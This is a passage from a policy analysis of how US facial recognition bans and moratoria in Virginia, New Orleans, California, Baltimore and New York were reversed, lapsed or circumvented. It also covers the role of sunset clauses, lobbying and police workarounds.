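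Vermont called its rule a moratorium and most people called Virginia's a ban, but the two were worded similarly. Vermont barred police from using facial recognition until the legislature approved it, and Virginia barred local police from using it unless the legislature did. This wording made it easier for Virginia's legislators to argue later that their ban had always been temporary.

### Virginia lifts its ban after a year

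Virginia's ban began with an investigation by the Virginian-Pilot, which found that gang detectives in Norfolk had used Clearview's app without city leaders' knowledge. Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic delegate, responded with a bill that would let local police use facial recognition only if their city or county passed an ordinance authorising it. Ryan McDougle, a Republican senator, made the bill much stricter by requiring approval from the state legislature instead. He wanted to avoid a "hodgepodge" of local laws, according to the Associated Press article *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*.

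Any system the legislature approved would also have to be under the exclusive control of the police department using it. Most agencies relied on Clearview, which ran its own database, so Aird called the bill a "de facto ban".

Virginia's House of Delegates passed the ban 100–0 in January 2021 as part of a block vote, which it uses for uncontested bills, and the Senate passed the amended version 39–0 in February, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 2031* (2021). The police hardly took part. The head of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association said afterwards that he had thought the version requiring only local approval had passed. His group asked the governor to make the law depend on a second vote the next year. The governor exempted airports instead, and the ban took effect on 1 July 2021.

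Less than seven months later Scott Surovell, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill to replace it. The voting was much closer this time, as the history in the Virginia General Assembly's *SB 741* (2022) shows:

- On 15 February 2022 the Senate passed the bill 26–14.
- On 3 March the House defeated it 46–53, then agreed to reconsider.
- On 9 March the House adopted further amendments and passed it 54–42. The Senate accepted the House version 27–13 the next day.
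- On 27 April the House split 49–49 on the governor's changes, voted again and accepted them 50–46.

The Senate votes are more revealing than the House votes because Virginia's senators did not face election in 2021. Almost the same senators who had unanimously backed the ban voted nearly two to one to replace it. The House's change from Democratic to Republican control explains little, since Republicans had also voted for the ban and both parties split over its replacement. The Republican speaker opposed the new bill, while his Democratic predecessor supported it.

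Several legislators said they had seen the 2021 ban as temporary, meant to give them time to evaluate the technology, according to Insurance Journal (2022). They may well have, but the law had no end date and did not require a review.

The Virginia General Assembly's new law, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), allowed police to use facial recognition for 14 purposes. The broadest was to help identify anyone officers reasonably suspected of a crime. Others included identifying victims, witnesses, missing people and the dead. Police could not use it to follow an identified person through public places in real time. They also could not cite a match to justify a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant could use a match as evidence of innocence. An operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a misdemeanour, and a second offence meant dismissal.

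The law also required the software to have scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in NIST testing on at least one relevant set of photos. A true positive rate measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. Wrongful arrests usually start when the software suggests the wrong person. Detroit police, for example, arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to grainy footage from a shop. The 98 percent rule does not limit such errors. A separate requirement for "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups might help, but it does not specify which kind of error it covers.

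A vendor also needed to reach 98 percent accuracy on only one set of test photos, which might be much clearer than images from a crime scene. Washington state was stricter and required agencies to run their own tests in working conditions. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, made a more basic objection, comparing the accuracy test to tackling police brutality by checking that the gun isn't racist, when the real problem is the person holding it.

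The 2022 law was stricter than the 2021 ban in one respect, because it also applied to the state police. They had their own software for searching mugshots, and six troopers had signed up for trial Clearview accounts without their supervisors' knowledge. Four of those accounts had been in use for months. Including the state police became a key issue for many legislators, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

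### New Orleans reverses itself

In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that New Orleans police had been using facial recognition despite years of official denials. The police superintendent apparently had not known about it. The next month the city council voted 6–1 to ban facial recognition, along with predictive policing software, "characteristic tracking" (searching video for people by features such as clothing) and devices that imitate cell towers to locate mobile phones.

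Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police soon asked for the technology back. In May 2022 the police superintendent told reporters that technology was "needed to solve these crimes". Homicides over the previous two years had been 67 percent higher than in the two years before that. Fox News reported that the city had recorded 148 homicides that year by the day of the council's vote in July, up from 113 by the same point in 2021.

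Murders had already surged when the council voted for the ban in December 2020, rising from about 120 in 2019, a multi-decade low, to about 200 in 2020. The 67 percent figure also includes part of 2020. Accounts of the reversal, such as one in Insurance Journal (2022), often say that the council passed the ban when crime was low. In fact, high crime did not stop the council from passing it, although another year and a half of high crime may have weakened support.

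The council's membership had also changed. Five of the seven members in July 2022 had taken office that January, so the reversal came mostly from new members rather than from members who had changed their minds. Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a councillor, was the clearest convert. As district attorney, he told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool".

Eugene Green, one of the new members, proposed a broad repeal in February 2022 but withdrew it in committee. In July he returned with a narrower version, which Myers describes in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. The new version kept the bans on predictive policing and characteristic tracking. Police still could not run facial recognition themselves, but they could ask a state intelligence centre to do it when investigating any of 39 violent crimes. A detective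 first had to try every other way of identifying the suspect and then get a supervisor's approval. Several people at the centre had to agree on a match before returning it.

The council passed Green's ordinance 4–2 on 21 July. Helena Moreno, who opposed it, was absent with Covid symptoms. Her vote would not have stopped the ordinance, but several amendments failed because she was absent. One would have required a judge's approval for each search and regular reports on whether the searches worked. Another would have barred police from using the technology to investigate abortions. Insurance Journal reported that the final ordinance required a judge's approval, but Myers reported from the meeting that this amendment had failed. Later accounts mention only an internal request form.

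The police offered little evidence that the technology had helped them before the ban. When councillor Lesli Harris asked Sergeant David Barnes how often his department had used it and with what results, he had no figures. In August the council unanimously passed a separate ordinance requiring the police to report their use, which restored part of what had been lost because Moreno was absent.

### Did lobbying or crime change the votes?

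Companies lobbied hardest in Virginia. Clearview hired six lobbyists there, according to Weiss (2022), who cites the Virginia Mercury. The SIA, whose members include Clearview, Idemia and Motorola Solutions, also wanted the ban lifted, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In its *SB 741 Support Letter* (2022), the Chamber urged the governor to sign the new bill.

The companies asked legislators to replace bans with rules, including accuracy tests, limits on permitted uses and human review of every match. Weiss reports that Clearview could already meet the 98 percent standard. This fits well with George Stigler's theory that industries shape regulation to suit themselves, since such a rule reopened the market to established vendors while shutting out weaker ones. Aird thought the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country. But a rule that suits an industry can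 still be a good one, and few people would want police to buy untested software.

The companies faced organised opposition. In *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), the ACLU of Virginia and five other groups, including the national association of criminal defence lawyers, wrote to legislators opposing the bill. The Virginia branch of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, also raised concerns, and nearly 900 people emailed the governor to ask for a veto. The companies did not always spend large sums either. Clearview spent only $120,000 on federal lobbying in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Critics of facial recognition out-lobbying well-known vendors*, although that figure excludes its spending in the states.

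The best evidence that lobbying mattered in Virginia is the contrast between 2021 and 2022. In 2021 companies had little input, police barely objected, and the ban passed unanimously. In 2022, Surovell said, company lobbyists came prepared, and more than half the Senate switched sides. But police and sheriffs had also become aware of the ban by then, and legislators were discussing particular crimes. The SIA's account mentions a serial murderer known as the "shopping cart killer" and an unsolved murder at a cash machine in Falls Church, where police had photos of the suspect but little else. The votes cannot show how much each influence contributed.

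Virginia seems to have reversed its ban because support for it was wide but shallow. Legislators approved the ban before they had heard from the people who would lose by it, and many changed their minds once they had. Rising crime alone does not explain the reversal well, because murders in the United States had already risen by nearly 30 percent in 2020 when Virginia's legislators passed the ban unanimously a few weeks into 2021. Mancur Olson's account of small groups with a lot at stake would predict the reversal, but the group here included the police as well as the vendors.

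Crime was probably more important in New Orleans, where murders were still rising and the police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. The pressure came from the police, the mayor and the NOLA Coalition, an alliance of more than a hundred local businesses and groups formed with the stated aim of reducing violent crime. Lifting the surveillance bans was one of its first demands. Technology vendors were much less visible than in Virginia. Most of those who lobbied against the bans had no surveillance technology to sell, and much of their lobbying was about fear of crime.

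Councillors and legislators argued intensely about facial recognition when they voted to allow it again, so neither reversal fits Anthony Downs's idea that people lose interest in a problem and let the response to it weaken. Public concern had moved from police misconduct to violent crime, which gave the technology's supporters an argument they had lacked in 2020.

### Did the police need it?

The strongest argument for lifting the New Orleans ban was a case that Barnes described to the council. During the ban, police had an image of a suspected serial rapist but could not run it through facial recognition. They eventually identified him from DNA, after he had abducted and raped another woman. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) recounts this case and one from Virginia, in which a facial recognition search helped clear a man whom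 a witness had blamed for a gang assault. He had been in jail elsewhere at the time.

One such case could justify many unproductive searches. But nobody can know whether the software would have found the rapist, and supporters chose the most persuasive examples. Opponents had their own examples. In 2022 the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jefferson Parish used facial recognition to get a warrant for a man in Georgia, who spent a week in jail for a handbag theft he had nothing to do with.

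The reporting rule of August 2022 provided better evidence. New Orleans police requested 15 facial recognition searches from October 2022 to July 2023, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). They cancelled one after identifying the suspect another way, and the department refused another because the policy did not allow searches for identity fraud. The remaining 13 searches produced five possible matches. Two were wrong. In a third case, police arrested someone else and noted that the man the software had matched was not in the area at the time of the killing. The other two cases were still open, and police had not arrested anyone the software had matched.

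Thirteen searches without an arrest are too few to show that the technology doesn't work. If one search in ten normally led to an arrest, 13 searches would still produce none about a quarter of the time. If one in five did, this would happen about 5 percent of the time. These were also difficult cases, because detectives had to try everything else first. Still, the claims in 2022 might have led someone to expect roughly that most searches would lead to an arrest, and these figures make that unlikely.

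The number of searches is more informative than the number of arrests. New Orleans had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, and murder was one of 39 crimes on the list. Even if all 13 searches had succeeded, they would have made little difference to crime in the city. The police had helped write the rules, and Green had presented them to the council as adequate safeguards, which weakens the argument that the rules were too restrictive for the police to use the technology properly.

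All 15 requests concerned Black people, 14 of them men, so Black residents bore all the risk of a false match in those nine months. This does not prove that officers chose cases unfairly, because the sample is small and New Orleans is a majority-Black city.

The official count also missed some police use of facial recognition. For two years, officers secretly received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network, in breach of the 2022 rules. The ACLU reports that the alerts played a part in dozens of arrests. Some officers evidently found the technology useful, though in the live form that the council had not agreed to.

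No police department in Virginia reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024, the first two years the new law allowed it, according to *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2025). The state police, whose use of the software had been an argument for the bill, reported no searches from 2022 to 2024 and gave up their system in March 2024.

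The department then surveyed 199 local and campus police forces to find out why. Of the 154 with usable answers, three said they had used the technology after all. Two had not reported it in order to protect open investigations, as the law allows, and one had not known that it had to report. Among the 132 forces that had never considered using it, about half said they could not afford it, 57 said they had never thought about it, and only a few cited the rules.

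A survey that counts a small town the same as a large county may understate demand. Fairfax County's police had used facial recognition more than 12,000 times before the ban, according to Surovell, who cited the number to argue that courts could never handle a warrant for every search. Yet Fairfax reported no use in 2023 or 2024. The police may have lost the habit during the ban, or they may never have relied on the searches as heavily as the number suggests. Legislators treated lifting the ban as urgent, but most police forces did not use the new permission, much as Kentucky lifted its nuclear moratorium long before anyone planned to build a reactor.

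### A ban abandoned, or a blunt rule replaced?

People who see these reversals as failures of restraint can point out that neither government waited for evidence. New Orleans restored the technology while its police admitted they had no figures on whether it worked. Virginia's legislators lifted their ban less than a year after it took effect, before they had the usage reports that could have informed the decision. The evidence on bias was mixed. Tests by the Department of Homeland Security found little difference in accuracy between skin tones, but the General Services Administration, which oversees federal contractors, reported at about the same time that major products disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

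People who see the reversals as corrections can reply that the bans caused real problems and that legislators had barely discussed them. The Virginia ban stopped local police from using facial recognition even to identify a corpse or a missing child, while the state police could keep using it without any special rules. Aird had said that citizens should know about and control how their police used the technology. The 2022 law required police to publish their policies and their use of the technology. It also required them to notify local officials before buying it, but not to get their approval, which Aird's original bill would have required.

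The second reading is more convincing for Virginia than for New Orleans. Virginia's legislators wrote detailed conditions, tightened them after the House rejected the bill, and extended them to the state police. They could have gone further, for example by requiring a warrant for the most intrusive searches, but the result was stricter than what existed before 2021. New Orleans also kept important limits, including the restriction to violent crime. But a proposal for judicial oversight failed because one councillor was ill, and the police then broke the rules they had asked for. That does not prove that keeping the ban would have worked better, because the department had hidden its use of facial recognition before the ban.

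Replacing a ban with conditions is an improvement only if the conditions last. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, the state's requirement to publish annual usage reports was due to end on 1 July 2026, four years after the law took effect.

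## Laws with an expiry date

Virginia's reporting rule could end on its expiry date without anyone voting against it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that a law with a sunset clause can otherwise be identical to a permanent one. The only difference is then that the temporary law ends if legislators do nothing.

This matters because a bill in most American states has to get through committees, two chambers and the governor, and its opponents can stop it at any stage. Gersen thinks blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law.

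### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that the supporters and opponents of a ban each have a 0.3 chance of being able to pass a bill in each legislative session. This figure is invented, but it shows how much the expiry date could matter over three sessions.

| Type of ban | What has to happen for it to survive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | Opponents fail to repeal it in all three sessions | 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 |
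| Expires after the third session | Opponents fail to repeal it in the first two, then supporters renew it | 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.15 |
| Needs renewal every session | Supporters renew it three times | 0.3³ ≈ 0.03 |

The gap depends mostly on how hard it is to pass a bill. If each side could pass one 50 percent of the time, all three bans would have the same chance of surviving, 0.125. The gap also depends on the two sides being equally strong, and an expiry date does little harm to a ban with strong backing. If supporters could pass a renewal 80 percent of the time and opponents could pass a repeal only 10 percent of the time, the standing ban would survive with probability 0.73 and the one that expires after three sessions with probability 0.65.

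The calculation also treats the sessions as independent, though most legislators return each time. At the other extreme, a side that could pass its bill once could pass it every time. The standing ban would then survive with probability 0.7 and the ban that needs renewal every session with probability 0.3, a much smaller gap.

Gersen's analysis suggests another correction, because opponents have little reason to spend effort repealing a three-year law when they can wait for it to expire. If they make no attempt in the first two sessions, the expiring ban's chance of survival doubles to 0.3, almost as high as the standing ban's. This protection is weaker for longer terms, because opponents will at first treat a ten-year law as permanent.

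### Why legislators add expiry dates

The calculation assumes that a ban has already passed, but it may pass only because it has an expiry date. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) attribute the recent revival of sunset clauses mainly to their use in limiting extraordinary or controversial measures. Opponents have less to lose from a temporary law. Gersen values a law by adding up its yearly effects and discounting later ones. If people value each year at 90 percent of the year before, opponents' total loss is ten times their annual loss under a permanent ban, but only 2.7 times under a three-year ban.

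Supporters have to weigh this against the ban's lower chance of survival. In the example above, if they cared only about having a ban in force after three sessions, the expiry date would be worth including only if it made passage more than 2.3 times as likely. A smaller increase might be enough if they also valued the years of restraint before then.

The evidence on whether expiry dates win votes is mixed. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested the idea on 1,639 American adults. Each read about a law with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, which had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. If legislators behave the same way, an expiry date would win few conservative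 votes for limits on police technology, which are usually a liberal cause. But the participants were not legislators bargaining over a bill, and the paper cites earlier research on Congress in which bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass.

Expiry dates can also force legislators to revisit a decision they made with little information. Gersen thinks this is especially useful for new risks, which the public often overestimates just after a frightening event. A temporary law lets legislators respond at once and decide on a permanent policy when people are calmer and know more. It may also make lobbyists more honest, because they will have to face the same legislators again at renewal. Alexander Hamilton made a related argument in 1787 for limiting army funding to two years at a time. He said each renewal would give the opposition a chance to alert the public.

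The argument for review is stronger when the technology is changing quickly. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Fernandes da Silva Ranchordas, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society and technology. Facial recognition is an example. One witness told Canada's Parliament that he used to complain that these systems didn't work and now more often complains that they do. He also said the technology would keep changing during any moratorium (openparliament.ca).

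But legislators can ignore what they learn. Gersen reports that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring, and found that renewal debates ranged from perfunctory to intense. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. From 1976, about half the American states tried broad sunset laws, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them after a review. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, concluded that these laws had abolished only trivial regulations. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports better results where lapse was a real possibility and renewal was not a habit.

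A temporary rule can also be a poor experiment, because people may behave differently when they know it will end. A company might wait out a three-year halt but develop a safer product if the ban were permanent.

### California's body cameras

In 2019 California banned police from using facial recognition with body cameras or other cameras that officers carry, or with footage from them. Assemblyman Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, cited errors and racial bias. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run photos of every state legislator through facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 of them, including Ting, with people in a mugshot database (Local News Matters, 2019).

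Ting added a three-year limit late in the bill's passage, according to the ACLU of Southern California. The Senate then passed the bill 22–15, one vote more than the required majority of all 40 senators. A permanent ban might well have failed, although the vote alone doesn't show how many senators supported the bill because it would expire.

This ban took away a tool that police were using, unlike Boston's. Officers in the San Diego region had scanned faces more than 65,000 times between 2016 and 2018, using phones and tablets connected to a database of about 1.8 million mugshots, according to Voice of San Diego (2022).

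The moratorium was due to end on 1 January 2023. In February 2022 Steven Bradford, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill to make it permanent, and at the last minute he offered a three-year extension instead. On 26 May the Senate voted 19–9 in favour, but the bill failed because it was two votes short of the 21 it needed (FastDemocracy, *SB 1038*, 2022). Senators agreed 38–0 to let Bradford try again, but the bill went to the inactive file the next day.

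Twelve senators had not voted. Two of them, Brian Jones and Ben Hueso, had supported the original moratorium, and the ACLU's test had wrongly matched both men. Their votes would have carried the bill through the Senate, although it would still have needed the Assembly's approval and the governor's signature. Jones's office told Voice of San Diego that he abstained "because the studies are still pending". The 2019 law had commissioned none, so legislators reached the deadline without the information that an expiry date is meant to allow time for.

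If the moratorium had been a standing ban, the same votes would have kept it in place. Its opponents would have needed 21 votes in the Senate to repeal it. They had nine, so they would have needed all twelve senators who did not vote. They would then have needed a majority in the Assembly and probably the governor's signature. This is much better evidence that the expiry date mattered than a comparison between states, because it involves the same senators and the same ban.

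Whether the moratorium should have lapsed is harder to judge. Sheriffs argued that facial recognition could help with mass shootings and thefts. A San Diego police captain said that without it officers had to drive people to the station to identify them, which made detentions longer. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023), staff of the Senate's public safety committee found no evidence that the moratorium had significantly hampered police. That finding carries limited weight, because none of the police agencies that Voice of San Diego asked had tracked whether scans led to arrests. The Assembly committee also cited a 2020 dissertation in which error rates reached 100 percent when the person wearing the camera was moving, which suggests that the concern about accuracy that had motivated the moratorium still applied.

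Supporters tried again in 2023, when Lori Wilson, a Democratic assemblywoman, proposed a new ten-year moratorium. The committee cut it to three years so that legislators could review the technology sooner. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement groups opposed it. In May the Assembly passed it 41–17, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), a group that favours limits on federal power. Forty-one votes is the smallest possible majority in the 80-member Assembly. A Senate committee approved the bill in June, but it never became law, and the ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists it as inactive.

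Ting had meanwhile switched to a bill that would have let police use facial recognition under written policies and barred arrests based on a match alone. It failed in February 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 642* (2023). Virginia had replaced its ban with detailed conditions, but California's ban lapsed, leaving police body cameras subject to neither a ban nor such conditions.

The immediate effect was probably small. None of the San Diego area agencies that Voice of San Diego surveyed had immediate plans to use the technology again in 2023. The city of San Diego had also passed an ordinance in 2022 requiring public meetings and a council vote before any department could adopt it, although officers on federal task forces did not have to disclose what they used.

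### Baltimore's private ban

Baltimore's 2021 ordinance applied to residents, businesses and most city agencies. Anyone who broke it risked a fine of up to $1,000 and a year in jail, which made it the first American law to treat private use of facial recognition as a crime, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *City of Baltimore May Criminalize the Use of Facial Recognition Technologies* (2021). It exempted security systems that control access to buildings and devices, and the state image database that city police searched.

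The state then controlled Baltimore's police, so the council had little power over them. The bill's sponsor, Kristerfer Burnett, said in Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition* (2021) that police could keep using what they had but could not acquire anything new. The department objected that this limit could make crimes harder to solve. The Security Industry Association and three other industry and technology policy groups had opposed the whole ordinance as too broad. They pointed to harmless uses, such as helping disabled people or checking patients' identities in hospitals.

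The ordinance was due to expire on 31 December 2022. The council could extend it for five years, but only if it studied the matter, held public hearings and concluded that the restrictions were in the public interest. Burnett said that a task force would consider whether to replace the moratorium with guidelines or a permanent ban.

In October 2022 a council committee discussed new restrictions that might also cover the police, according to WYPR's *Baltimore City Council pushes forward facial recognition tech regulation for police* (2022). The council did not pass them before the moratorium lapsed. "There isn't political will to maintain a permanent ban," Burnett said in Baltimore Beat's *Baltimore could see more surveillance as facial recognition technology moratorium ends*. He thought many colleagues had come to believe the city needed more tools against violent crime.

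Baltimore had just recorded more than 300 homicides for the eighth year in a row, but that streak had begun in 2015, years before the council passed the moratorium. As in New Orleans, high crime did not prevent the restriction, though it may have made the restriction harder to defend once its supporters needed another vote.

Burnett returned in 2023 with two bills that would regulate facial recognition instead of banning it. They would require council approval for surveillance purchases and stop police from using the technology at protests, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Proposals to curb facial recognition could test Baltimore authority over police*. Biometric Update's *Baltimore considers bills to restrict facial recognition use by police, businesses* reported that two committees discussed the bills that November without voting on them. By then, businesses had been free to use the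 technology for almost a year, because the existing rules had expired on schedule while the council was still working on replacements.

### New York's schools

In December 2020 New York State stopped public and private schools from buying or using any biometric identification, including facial recognition and fingerprint readers. Under the law, the moratorium could not end before 1 July 2022. After that it would continue until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination*. The commissioner had to wait for a report from the state's technology office before doing so.

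Baltimore's council had to complete a study to keep its moratorium. New York's moratorium stayed in force when July 2022 passed without a decision, because New York had to complete a study before lifting it.

In September 2023 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in schools after the state's report concluded that the risks to pupils' privacy outweighed the potential security benefits. Her order also noted that there was little information about using the technology to detect or prevent violence, Newsday reported. Schools that had bought facial recognition with state bond money had to stop using it and certify that they had, according to the New York State Education Department (2023). Schools could decide for themselves about other biometrics, such as fingerprints, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

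The order made the moratorium's ban on facial recognition permanent and ended the rest, so two accounts with opposite headlines are both accurate: the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) and JURIST's *New York bans the use of facial recognition technology in schools* (2023). This is a good example of what a review should do, because Rosa separated the uses she considered dangerous from the ones she thought schools could manage. The state's school boards association had opposed the 2020 law, but the head of its Long Island counterpart told Newsday that his group agreed with her decision.

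### The internet tax moratorium

The longest-lived of these moratoria restrained governments. In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also created a commission to study how to tax online commerce. The commission reported in 2000 without reaching the two-thirds majority it needed to make a formal recommendation.

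Congress renewed the moratorium in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then passed several short extensions in 2014 and 2015. In February 2016 it made the moratorium permanent as part of a trade law. The moratorium had lapsed twice, for about five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003. The second lapse came during a dispute with senators who wanted to protect state revenue. Several of them, including Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, were former governors. Congress then made the 2004 renewal retroactive, so a lapse need not be final if supporters are strong enough to restore the moratorium.

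The moratorium on internet access taxes had strong support. Internet providers wanted it, and their customers would have seen any new tax on their bills. The 2007 renewal passed the House 402–0. The states that stood to lose the most had less reason to fight it, because Congress let those already taxing internet access continue until 2020. Supporters could expect to win nearly every renewal, so their chances were much higher than the 0.3 used in the calculation.

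### Why two lapsed and two lasted

| Moratorium | If nobody acted | Required study | Who gained from keeping it | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California body cameras | It ended | None | The public, with civil rights groups campaigning for it | Police and sheriffs | Lapsed, January 2023 |
| Baltimore | It ended | Before any renewal | Residents, with local activists campaigning for it | Police, security and technology groups | Lapsed, end of 2022 |
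| New York schools | It continued | Before any authorisation | Pupils and parents | School boards, at first | Ban on facial recognition, 2023 |
| Internet access taxes | It ended | A commission, which reported in 2000 | Internet providers and their customers | State and local governments | Permanent, 2016 |

The two moratoria that lasted had different advantages. The internet tax moratorium had to survive repeated votes, but companies had a direct financial interest in winning them. New York's schools moratorium had no comparable industry behind it, but it stayed in force until an official decided otherwise. The California and Baltimore moratoria had neither advantage. Their supporters needed new majorities to protect a benefit spread thinly across the public, against police forces that wanted the technology. These outcomes fit well with Mancur Olson's account of organised interests and with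 the idea that inaction favours whatever happens by default.

Four cases are too few to show which explanation matters more. The California vote is the best evidence that the default matters on its own, because a 19 to 9 majority would have easily defeated an attempt to repeal a ban with no expiry date. The contrast with Virginia and New Orleans, where opponents had to win votes to lift the bans, is weaker evidence for this because those opponents succeeded.

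Requiring a study does not seem to be enough. Baltimore's ordinance called for one and still lapsed, and Congress kept renewing the internet tax moratorium after its commission failed to agree. The study probably mattered more in New York because the moratorium could not end without it. But officials can prolong that kind of restriction by delaying the report. New York's moratorium ran almost 15 months past its earliest end date, and schools had to do without fingerprint readers that the state eventually decided to allow. Someone who thinks the original restriction was too blunt could reasonably prefer Baltimore's version, which put the burden on those who wanted to keep the restriction.

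Expiry dates can also favor restraint. When a city's contract for police cameras expires, the people who want the cameras need a new decision to keep them.

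## How bans weakened without being repealed

San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition has no expiry date and has not been repealed. Since it passed, however, the city's police have obtained facial recognition searches from other agencies, and voters have approved a measure that may exempt police drones from the ban. Restrictions elsewhere have weakened in similar ways.

### Asking another police force

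Police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, got around their cities' bans on facial recognition by asking other agencies to run searches for them, as MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post. San Francisco police requested at least five searches, none of which returned a match. Austin police received results from at least 13 searches between May 2022 and January 2024, and some apparently identified suspects.

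Most of the Austin results came from one officer in Leander, a suburb whose police had a Clearview account. Austin officers passed his name around, and one detective wrote to him on the robbery unit's recommendation. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times, and in at least seven other cases Leander police sent results without a clear request. Clearview forbade customers to share their access with other agencies, but the Leander officer could paste results into an email.

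Austin's rules clearly prohibited this. The city's 2020 resolution barred employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. San Francisco's wording is less clear. Its Administrative Code forbids departments to use facial recognition, or information from it, on "City-issued" software and devices, which, read literally, might allow a search on another agency's computer. But the code also excuses results that arrive unrequested, provided the department logs them, and this exception would have little purpose if officers could freely request them. A police spokesman accepted that the five requests had violated the ordinance.

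The San Francisco department faced no consequences from the city, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined any officers. Austin's department said nobody had authorised the searches, and it opened a review.

The exception for unrequested results gives police another way around the ban. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran it through facial recognition and sent back a name. In The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, the centre's director said it is outside the city's jurisdiction and runs such a search whenever it is asked to identify someone. An officer who knows this can get a facial recognition search without asking for one. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told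 MacMillan that police commonly did so. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and said its officers had recognised the man in the 2020 case themselves.

Some bans openly permit such help. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get results through other agencies or businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance, for example, exempts technology run by another government body. Ricky Burgess, a councillor who voted for it under protest, called the ordinance "window dressing". The exception is defensible, since few residents would want their police to ignore an FBI lead on a murderer. But a ban with this exception mainly stops the city from buying its own software.

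Police around San Diego made 65,000 scans before California's moratorium, compared with five known searches that worked around San Francisco's ban. The comparison is rough, because police around San Diego could scan people on the street with a phone, but it suggests that San Francisco's ban prevented most of the use that would otherwise have occurred. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, so the true number of searches could be well above five, but it would have to be far higher for the ban to have made no difference.

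### A private camera network in New Orleans

Project NOLA had a much larger effect. This nonprofit, run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, operates more than 5,000 cameras in New Orleans, about 200 of which can recognise faces. Its software compared passers-by with a watchlist. When it found a match, an app sent police officers the person's name and location, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Lagarde said police could not add people to the list or remove them.

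The city's 2022 ordinance let officers request facial recognition searches from a third party in cases of violent crime or missing people. It also let them use facial recognition evidence that someone volunteered, but barred them from using the technology as a general surveillance tool.

The provision for volunteered evidence is a weak defense of the alerts. A private group sent them, but officers installed the app to receive them. Scanning every passerby for people on a list is also surveillance, even if it helps solve particular crimes. The advocacy director of the ACLU of Louisiana said the ordinance did not permit live recognition by an outside group, according to Michigan Public (2025). Lagarde said the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had assured him that the alerts complied with city policy.

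The official route was slow and rarely helped. A federal audit found that officers made only 19 formal requests in 2023, one of which produced a useful match. Several investigators told the auditors that the delays and the low chance of success made them reluctant to try again. Officers were not entitled to overrule the council's ban on live recognition in secret, although supporters of the technology can reasonably say that the council had authorised a tool that barely worked while forbidding one that did.

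In February 2025 the Washington Post began asking for records about the alerts. In April, after a police captain raised concerns, Kirkpatrick suspended them, first in the district that includes the French Quarter and then across the city. The next month ten men escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA's system spotted two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alarm, and police quickly captured both, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission. This is probably the best case for live recognition, because the police were looking for known people and had little time.

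Kirkpatrick then asked the council to change the law. A proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first major American city to authorise live facial recognition (Agaro, *Project Dystopia*, 2025). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it would have required police to report details of the software and its accuracy, and barred them from using it to target undocumented immigrants or people seeking abortions. Councillor Oliver Thomas withdrew it on 21 August 2025, according to Action Network's campaign page *Stop Ordinance 35,137*. The council was still delaying a decision in September (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025), and it ultimately declined to legalise the system.

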